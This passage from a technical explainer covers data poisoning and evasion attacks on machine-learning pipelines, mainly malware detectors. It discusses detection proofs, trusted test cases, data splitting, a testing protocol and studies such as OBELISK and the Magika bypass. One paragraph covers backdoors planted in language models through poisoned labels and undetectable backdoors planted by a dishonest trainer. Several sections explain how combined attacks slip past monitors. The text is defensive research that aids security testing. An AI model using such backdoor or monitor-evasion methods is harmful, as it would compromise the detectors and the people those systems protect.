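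Part of the damage may have come from the threshold. False alarms also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, while the detector's AUC stayed at about 0.992. The poisoned detector ranked files about as well as before but required a higher score to classify one as malicious. A defender who noticed this could have lowered the threshold. Performance stayed stable when the poisoned files had correct labels, so the attack needed both labelling and filtering to fail.

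### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

Despite the failures so far, a careful attacker cannot always stay hidden. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves this for one setting, in which the defender has two datasets and knows that one of them is clean. The test compares what the two datasets imply about the same item.

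For each possible label, the test calculates a p-value, the share of items in the dataset that are at least as unusual as the new item would be with that label. It keeps the labels whose p-value is above a cut-off ε. If the clean dataset and the suspect one have no kept labels in common, the test flags the item as poisoned.

For example, a photo might show a stop sign with a sticker on it. With the clean dataset, the p-values might be 0.60 for "stop" and 0.01 for "speed limit". With the poisoned one, they might be 0.02 and 0.70. At a cut-off of 0.05, the clean dataset supports only "stop" and the poisoned one only "speed limit", so the test raises an alarm.

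For two clean and independent datasets, the probability of such a complete disagreement is at most

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^2$$

or 9.75% at a cut-off of 0.05. An effective attack always produces one. That second part follows almost directly from the definition of "effective", which requires the attacker's label to be implausible under the clean data and the only plausible label under the poisoned data. An attack that merely makes the right label less certain does not count.

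The researchers tested this on photos of everyday objects and of traffic signs, using a small patch as the trigger. With 1% of the photos poisoned in each pass through the training data and a cut-off of 0.05, the test missed 1.4% of the poisoned object photos and 1.7% of the poisoned sign photos. The false alarm rate was 1.6% for objects and 0% for signs. With only 0.01% of the photos poisoned, the attack on the signs still worked 88% of the time, and the test missed 27.5% of the patched photos.

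They also tried Witches' Brew, an attack that makes tiny changes to many training pictures so that the model misjudges one particular picture, which the attacker leaves unaltered. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. The test had a miss rate of 9% and a false-alarm rate of 3%.

The guarantee has several assumptions:

- The order of the clean data must carry no information, which statisticians call exchangeability. A stream of malware that changes from month to month does not satisfy this.
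- The attacker alters existing items and adds a trigger. Esfandiari and colleagues say that their definition does not cover attacks that add new items, as the bridge and the 24 files do.
- There is a finite list of labels, so the result does not apply to regression.
- The defender already has data known to be clean. The researchers do not know how much is necessary.

The bound on false alarms also applies to independent datasets, whereas the suspect dataset in the experiments was a poisoned copy of the clean one. The proof therefore does not contradict the 2013 conjecture. But the comparison behind the test could be useful in the malware pipeline. A detector trained before the attack would classify the hidden family as malicious, and one trained afterwards would classify it as harmless. The company would notice the disagreement if it ran both detectors on a file from that family.

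Other results depend on how the attacker reaches the model. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that a defender can work out an attacker's trigger rule if the rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. For example, if 500 labelled examples are enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with 500 similar examples can repeat the training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

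That defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, so she must already know something is wrong. Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a trigger rule differs from detecting a backdoor. The proof also excludes poison whose content the attacker has designed around the defender's secret.

When the attacker controls the training process, detection can be impossible. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a large class of networks so that the model is statistically almost identical to an honestly trained one, even to someone who sees every weight. An attacker who only submits data has less control, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this kind of poisoning can leave recognisable traces in what the model learns.

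Whether checks catch a combined attack also depends on what the defender can access. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers an auditor who has the finished model but not its training data, perhaps because the attacker deleted the poison. A company that runs its own pipeline is better placed because it can keep every file, intermediate result and old model for comparison.

### Trusted test cases

Testing each group separately is a fairly easy way to address the weakness of averages. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of files. In a fresh random sample of 500 files, its measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. If an attack hides a family that makes up 2% of the files, overall accuracy drops by about two standard deviations, too little to trigger an alarm set at 2.71 standard deviations.

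The company could instead test five files from each of 100 families, which also takes 500 files. A detector that misses 5% of each family would miss four or more of the five by chance only about once in 33,000 tests. Checking all 100 families would cause a false alarm about 0.3% of the time. If the attack hides a family completely, the detector misses all five of its files and the alarm is certain. (Files from one family resemble each other, so real misses would tend to occur together and cause more false alarms than this.)

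The trusted labels have to come from outside the pipeline, not from the poisoned clusters. The company must also have already identified the malware family, so it would have no test files for a new trojan.

Trusted cases can also show which component failed. If the company sends the five files through the whole pipeline, it can record which cluster each file joins, whether the identifying feature is still on the list, and how the classifier scores each file. In the 4,000-file example, the company would see both the merged cluster and the missing feature, and could connect the two.

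### Signed records of where data came from

Dahme proposes that each stage of a pipeline sign its output and that the next stage check the signature before using the output. The system uses a Merkle tree to combine the fingerprints of all files and labels into a single code. If one label changes, the code changes and training stops.

This would have prevented the attack on the truck labels if the attacker had changed them after someone signed the correct ones. It does little against outsiders who submit poisoned data through the normal route, because the company would sign their files along with everyone else's. Esfandiari and colleagues describe a similar problem with Wikipedia, which regularly publishes copies of its content. An attacker can edit pages just before a copy is made, so that volunteers don't have time to undo the changes. A signature on that copy would only prove that the poisoned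 text came from Wikipedia.

Records of origin are more useful for an investigation. If the company knows who submitted the bridge file, it can look up that person's other files and may find the 24 that affected feature selection. It can then remove all 25 and run the pipeline again. The attacker could use a separate account for each file, but that takes more work, and 25 new accounts might look suspicious.

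### Separate data for each component

A combined attack is easier when the same files reach every component. The company could instead randomly divide its files into three parts and use one for clustering, one for feature selection and one for training. It would then give each file outside the clustering part the label of the nearest cluster.

In the 4,000-file example, the single bridge file would then have only a one-in-three chance of reaching the clustering step. If it went to either of the other parts, the clusters would stay separate and the attack would fail.

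The split is much less effective against the 24 added files. Feature selection would receive about 8 of them, along with about 27 of the family's 80 files. The attacker's share is the same as before, so if the bridge has worked, the expected proportion of files labelled malicious is still 38%, just under the cut-off of 40%. With so few files, chance matters more, and the proportion would fall below the cut-off a little under 60% of the time. The whole attack would therefore succeed about one time in five, assuming that the bridge still joins the same two clusters when two-thirds of the files are missing.

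The attacker can improve her chances by submitting more bridges. With five similar copies, the probability that at least one reaches the clustering step is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. The company can counter this by putting near-identical files into the same part. Dolejš and colleagues used a similarity fingerprint to find near-duplicates in their malware collection, and the same method would work here. The attacker would then have to design five different programs that all connect the same two clusters.

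Splitting the data has a drawback even without an attack, because each component learns from only a third of the files. A rare family with nine files would leave about three for clustering, which may be too few to form a group. The company could avoid most of this loss by letting the components share data and keeping separate files only for the monitors, as Dolejš and colleagues did for their filter. That protects the baselines from new poison, but the bridge file is then as likely to reach the clusters as it would be without a split.

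## How to test the security of a whole pipeline

Monitors and separate data should make an attack harder, but a company won't know how much harder until it tests the whole pipeline under attack. An ordinary test holds back some of the collected data and measures how well the classifier handles them. This works only if later data resemble the collected data, and an attacker has an incentive to make them different.

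### The 2014 procedure

In the evaluation procedure that Biggio and colleagues published in 2014, testers simulate an attack and generate the data it would produce. They begin with an attack scenario, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and work out her best strategy from it. They then describe the resulting data with three probabilities:

$$p(X, Y, A) = p(Y)\;p(A \mid Y)\;p(X \mid Y, A)$$

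*Y* is the label (legitimate or malicious), *A* records whether the attacker manipulated the example, and *X* stands for its features. To generate an example, the testers draw its label, then whether the attacker manipulated it given that label, and finally its features. The features of untouched examples come from the collected data, and those of manipulated examples come from a pool of simulated attacks. If half the examples are malicious and the attacker manipulates a fifth of those, a tenth of the generated examples are attacks.

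The training and test sets each have their own version of the formula, because poisoning changes the training set and evasion changes the test set. The testers train and test the classifier at several attack strengths and plot its performance against attack strength. The point at zero strength is the result of an ordinary test.

One case study concerned a network intrusion detector that learns what normal traffic looks like from the packets that reach a web server, and flags packets that look different. It describes each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. An attacker planning an intrusion can shuffle the bytes of a malicious packet and send the result while the detector is learning. The shuffled packet is harmless, so nobody has a reason to remove it, but it has the same byte frequencies as the malicious one.

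Designers of such a detector must choose a setting, γ, that controls how closely the model follows individual training packets. Biggio and colleagues trained the detector on 20,000 normal packets from one day and tested it on 20,000 from the next, plus 205 malicious ones. Without an attack, γ = 0.5 did slightly better than γ = 0.01, but it did worse once attack packets made up about 1% of the training data (roughly 200 packets). With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until attack packets made up more than 30%. With γ = 0.5, the model forms a peak around each training packet, so every attack packet in the training data helps similar intrusions pass as normal.

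An ordinary test would therefore have led the designers to choose the setting that was much easier to poison. The simulation favoured the attacker, however, because her packets had exactly the same byte frequencies as the intrusions in the test.

### From one classifier to several components

The 2014 procedure generates feature vectors that already have labels. In the malware pipeline, the labels depend on the clusters and the features depend on the labels, so testers have to add whole files at the start and rerun every step. If they gave the bridge file a label and added it to the classifier's training data, they would miss its main effect, changing the labels of other files.

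Biggio and colleagues point out that their model can also describe several attacks at once. The single variable *A* becomes a list, *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>m</sub>, with one entry for each kind of manipulation, and a joint distribution describes how the manipulations depend on one another. In the 4,000-file example, the bridge has the first manipulation and the 24 added carriers have the second. A file that was both a bridge and a carrier would have both manipulations.

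Counting a system's components cannot replace such a test, because defeating one component may be enough to defeat the system. Another of the 2014 case studies examined a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint. At one setting, the system accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. A perfect fake of the victim's face alone raised the acceptance rate for impostors to 10%, and a perfect fake of the fingerprint alone raised it to about 70%, although many people had expected that an attacker would need to fake both. The system multiplied the evidence from the two checks, so a very good match on one could make up for a poor match on the other.

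### A protocol with eight conditions

For a pipeline with three components that an attacker might disturb, the test could go as follows:

1. Map which data reach which component, including any route that skips one.
2. Fix the attacker's goal, her knowledge and her total budget before running any attack.
3. Run the pipeline with no attack, with each of the three attacks alone, with each of the three pairs, and with all three together. This makes eight conditions.
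4. In every run, record the end-to-end damage, the damage to the group the attacker targets, and each monitor's score and alarms.
5. Repeat the attacks with an attacker who knows the monitors and plans around them.

Mapping a pipeline often requires a separate experiment. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked the pipeline that scans Gmail attachments. Running the most advanced scanners on every file would be too slow, so Gmail used a neural network called Magika to identify each file's type and send it to a suitable scanner. Magika read only 1,536 bytes, taken from the beginning, middle and end of the file. By changing 13 of those bytes, the researchers could make it misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats, and the files still worked.

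That result concerned one component. When the researchers tried to send malware through the whole system, they found that a file name ending in ".pdf" seemed to send a file straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika would classify it. They removed the ending and altered the file to fool older file-type checks as well as Magika, and Gmail delivered it to another of their accounts. A test of Magika alone would not have revealed the route based on file names. One delivered file shows that the attack is possible, but it does not give a success rate for the whole pipeline. Google has since deployed a version of Magika for which a well-resourced attacker must change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

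In the fourth step, testers should record the monitors' scores as well as their alarms, so that they can work out afterwards what a joint monitor would have caught without rerunning the attacks. The runs with no attack should cover several ordinary batches, to show how much each score normally varies.

### The interaction effect

Let *D*<sub>1</sub> be the damage that the first attack does alone, compared with no attack, let *D*<sub>2</sub> be the damage of the second alone, and let *D*<sub>12</sub> be the damage when both run together. The interaction effect is

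$$I_{12} = D_{12} - D_1 - D_2$$

In the 4,000-file example, neither the bridge nor the 24 carriers do any damage alone, but together they hide the whole family. *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> are therefore 0, and *D*<sub>12</sub> and the interaction effect are both 100 percentage points. The interaction effect would be only about 2 points if it were measured by the error on all files, because the family is 2% of the data. The protocol records both kinds of damage for this reason.

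With three attacks, the whole interaction effect is *D*<sub>123</sub> − *D*<sub>1</sub> − *D*<sub>2</sub> − *D*<sub>3</sub>. Part of it may come from a single pair. To find what appears only when all three run together, testers calculate

$$D_{123} - D_{12} - D_{13} - D_{23} + D_1 + D_2 + D_3$$

Suppose the attacker in the example also attacks training, and this third attack adds nothing. *D*<sub>123</sub> is then 100, the same as *D*<sub>12</sub>, and every other term is 0. The total interaction effect is 100 points, but the three-way part is 0, so the company knows to look at clustering and feature selection.

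The interaction effect is misleading when the single attacks are strong. If each of two attacks hides 70% of a family, their sum is 140 points, but the pair can't hide more than 100%. The interaction effect is then at most −40 points, however well the attacks work together. Testers should therefore include attacks weak enough that the pair could exceed the sum.

Random variation matters more here than in an ordinary test, because the interaction effect combines the results of four conditions (no attack, each attack alone, and both). If detection varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the runs are independent, the interaction effect has a standard deviation of 6 points. Averaging over 20 repetitions reduces this to about 1.3 points. Using the same clean files and random numbers in all four conditions removes some of the variation.

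The classifier's threshold can also distort the result. Dolejš and colleagues poisoned their malware detector with programs that had two extra list entries, two extra sections, or both. The share of malware it detected fell by 8.7, 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points respectively, which gives an interaction effect of about −9 points. This does not establish that the two changes cancel out, because the poison made up 2.9% of the training data in the first case and more than 5% in the other two. The first detector also had the higher threshold mentioned earlier, so a fair comparison would set every detector to the same false-alarm rate. Moreover, the experiment varied how the attacker changed each program, so it did not compare attacks on different components.

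### Holding the total budget fixed

A large interaction effect does not prove that attacking two components is better than attacking one. In the 4,000-file example, an attacker who leaves the clusters alone needs 121 carriers to hide the family. Suppose she prepares two batches of 61. Neither batch has any effect alone, but together they have enough carriers to hide the family. The interaction effect is therefore 100 points, even though both batches attack feature selection.

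A second comparison removes this problem by giving every attack the same total budget, *m*. The attacker can spend all of it on one component or divide it, and she plans each version afresh. The advantage of combining is then

$$D_{12}(m) - \max\{D_1(m),\, D_2(m)\}$$

The table applies this to the example with a budget of 25 files. The last column adds the two monitors described earlier, one on the number of clusters and one on new files that share a rare feature.

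| Attack with up to 25 files | No monitors | Must not trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering only | Hides the family with two bridges | Fails |
| Feature selection only | Fails | Fails |
| Both | Hides the family | Hides the family |

Without monitors, the advantage of combining is 0, because two bridges are enough, with 23 files to spare. If the attacker has to avoid alarms, the advantage is 100 points. The interaction effect is the same in both cases, so the company can't use it to tell which situation it is in.

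The example also shows why testers need to repeat the attacks with an attacker who knows the monitors. An attacker who doesn't know them would choose the two bridges, which need the fewest files, and would trigger the cluster alarm. A company that stopped testing there would think its monitors were working. But an attacker who knows them would switch to one bridge and 24 carriers and succeed without an alarm. Rerunning the old attack files with the monitors switched on is not enough, because the attacker's best plan changes.

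To test the conjecture's claim about stealth, the company also has to compare attacks that do equal damage. In a real pipeline, the monitors' scores vary by chance, so testers would run each attack many times and count how often it triggers an alarm.

### A Windows malware detector built in layers

*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) tests a complete malware detector, rather than a single layer, against evasion. The team built the detector, OBELISK, and modelled it on what antivirus companies disclose about their products. The team includes Biggio and Roli, two of the three researchers who proposed the 2013 conjecture.

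OBELISK has three layers. The first compares a file with 236 signatures, which are patterns found in known malware, and with a list of known Windows system files. If nothing matches, the static layer, which doesn't run the file, uses a model built from decision trees to estimate the probability that the file is malicious. The last, dynamic layer runs the program in an emulator, which is software that imitates Windows, and a neural network classifies the record of what the program did.

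Running a program in the emulator takes about 8.1 seconds, while extracting the features for the static layer takes about 0.26 seconds. In the standard version of OBELISK, every file that the static layer does not classify as malicious goes on to the emulator, and the average file takes at least 4 seconds. In faster versions, the static layer classifies a file as benign if its probability of being malicious is below a small limit, δ, and as malicious if the probability is above 1 − δ. Only files between these limits go to the emulator, which makes most of these versions about ten times as fast.

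Ponte and colleagues compared 37 versions, which differed in δ and in whether each layer learned from all the training data or only from the files that earlier layers had left undecided. Every version that trained the dynamic layer on all the emulator records took at least 100 hours to train, and most of that time went on preparing the data. The fastest version to train used only 3,373 of the 67,611 available records. It still detected about 96% of malware, with false alarms on about 1% of harmless files.

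The researchers then took 700 malware programs and altered them by adding bytes at the end or inserting sections copied from harmless programs. They planned the changes under four threat models, which differ in what the attacker knows. In the standard version, her knowledge of the signatures made a big difference to how many attacks the first layer stopped:

| What the attacker knows | Attacks stopped by signatures |
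|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside of the system | About 75% |
| The signatures | About 25% |
| The static model | About 75% |
| The signatures and the static model | About 25% |

An attacker who knew the static model perfectly but not the signatures still lost most of her files at the first layer, because they often contained fragments that matched a signature and she had no reason to avoid them. The attacker in the last row planned for both layers at once, which is a combined attack by evasion. The figures cover only the first layer, and later layers could still catch some files that got past it.

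The standard version was the most robust under nearly all the threat models. The versions that trained both models on reduced data were the least robust, including the quick one that did well on ordinary files. That version used the highest δ, about 0.037, so an attacker only had to get a file's probability below 3.7% to keep the emulator from running it. Its dynamic layer had learned from so few records that it stopped almost none of the files that did reach the emulator.

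### What separate tests would have missed

Under attack, the signatures were often the most important part of the system, but a test of accuracy on ordinary files would make them look minor because they correctly decided only about 13% of those cases. A test of the dynamic model alone would have measured how well it judges attack files, but not how many of those files reach it.

Testing one layer can also make a system look worse than it is. In an earlier experiment on a similar pipeline, *SLIFER* (2024) used 388 altered malware files, all of which got past the static model they were designed to fool. A test of that model alone would have given a detection rate of zero. The full pipeline caught 86% of them. It caught 76% without the dynamic layer and 71% without signatures, although signatures had seemed the weakest layer on ordinary malware. Some files crashed the emulator, and the pipeline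 let these through as harmless. Treating them as malware would have raised the detection rate from 86% to 93% but would also have caused many more false alarms, because harmless programs crashed the emulator too.

A comparison that leaves out one of the conditions can be hard to interpret. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) found that a system was more robust when its model learned only from files that no signature had matched. The 2026 study found that reducing the training data made systems less robust. The earlier study compared a model trained on all the data and used without signatures to a system that combined signatures with a model trained on the reduced data. Because two things changed at once, the improvement may have come from the signatures and not from the training data. The 2026 study included the missing condition,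 signatures with a model trained on all the data, which separates the two explanations.

### Poisoning needs a test of its own

In these experiments, the attacker altered files after the system had finished learning. Ponte and colleagues leave poisoning to future work. Their results can't be used to predict its effects, because poisoning changes the components themselves, and in a system like OBELISK a change to one component affects how the next one learns.

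The choice of signatures is an example. To avoid false alarms, the researchers discarded every signature that matched even one harmless file in the training data. If a company repeated this step automatically on files from outside, an attacker could remove a signature by submitting one file that contains its pattern and is labeled harmless. Poisoning the static layer could similarly affect the dynamic layer. In the versions with reduced data, the dynamic layer is trained only on files that the static layer classifies with low confidence, so an attacker who gets the static layer to classify her malware with high confidence also keeps it out of the dynamic layer's training data.

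Nobody has tested these possible attacks on OBELISK, but they fit the eight conditions well. One would target the choice of signatures, another the static model and a third the dynamic model. The testers would retrain the whole system in each condition, then measure how much of the attacker's malware gets through.

### Limits of the test

The number of conditions doubles with each component, so three components need eight conditions and ten need 1,024. Testing only single attacks and pairs would reduce the 1,024 to 56, but would miss an attack that works only when three components fail together. Dividing the budget adds more cases, since there are 351 ways to divide 25 files among three attacks.

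Each case may also be slow to run. Ponte and colleagues did not let their attacker plan against OBELISK's final output, because she would have had to wait for the emulator after every attempt. Their attacks could make up to 500 attempts per file. If every attempt reached the emulator, 700 files would take about 33 days, processed one at a time. Testers can save time by storing the emulator's records for the clean files, or by searching for attacks on a simplified copy of the pipeline. They should still run the best attacks they find on the full system.

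A weak simulated attack makes a pipeline look more secure than it is. The 2014 procedure offers only general guidance on how to simulate an attacker, and its results depend on the quality of the simulation. Ponte and colleagues say that their figures are an upper limit on OBELISK's robustness, since an attacker who planned against the whole system would do at least as well. One useful check is to run each attack on the component it targets, with no monitors and a generous budget. If the attack fails even then, its failure against the whole pipeline is little evidence that the pipeline is secure.

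A larger attack can be weaker. In the 2025 study, detection fell or stayed about the same when the attacker inserted 10 or 20 sections from harmless programs, but rose again when she inserted 30 or 50. The larger sets included fragments of one particular program that matched a signature, although the complete program did not. Testers who tried only the largest attack would have underestimated the danger, because a careful attacker would use fewer sections or leave that program out.

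A test result also becomes outdated when the company retrains the pipeline. Nasr and colleagues trained new copies of Magika that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data. Attacks that changed 10 bytes worked 90% of the time on the copy they were designed for, but only 35% of the time on another copy. But an attacker who trained several copies and looked for changes that fooled them all did almost as well as one with the exact model. A company that tests its retrained system only with saved attack files may therefore think the system has become safer when a new attack would still work.

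Components with a cut-off can change more abruptly. The combined attack in the 4,000-file example only just succeeds, so ten more files from the family in the remaining malicious cluster would defeat it. The same update could move another family closer to the cut-off. After each retraining, the company can check with little effort how close its clusters, labels and selected features are to changing, and repeat the full test if they are closer than before.
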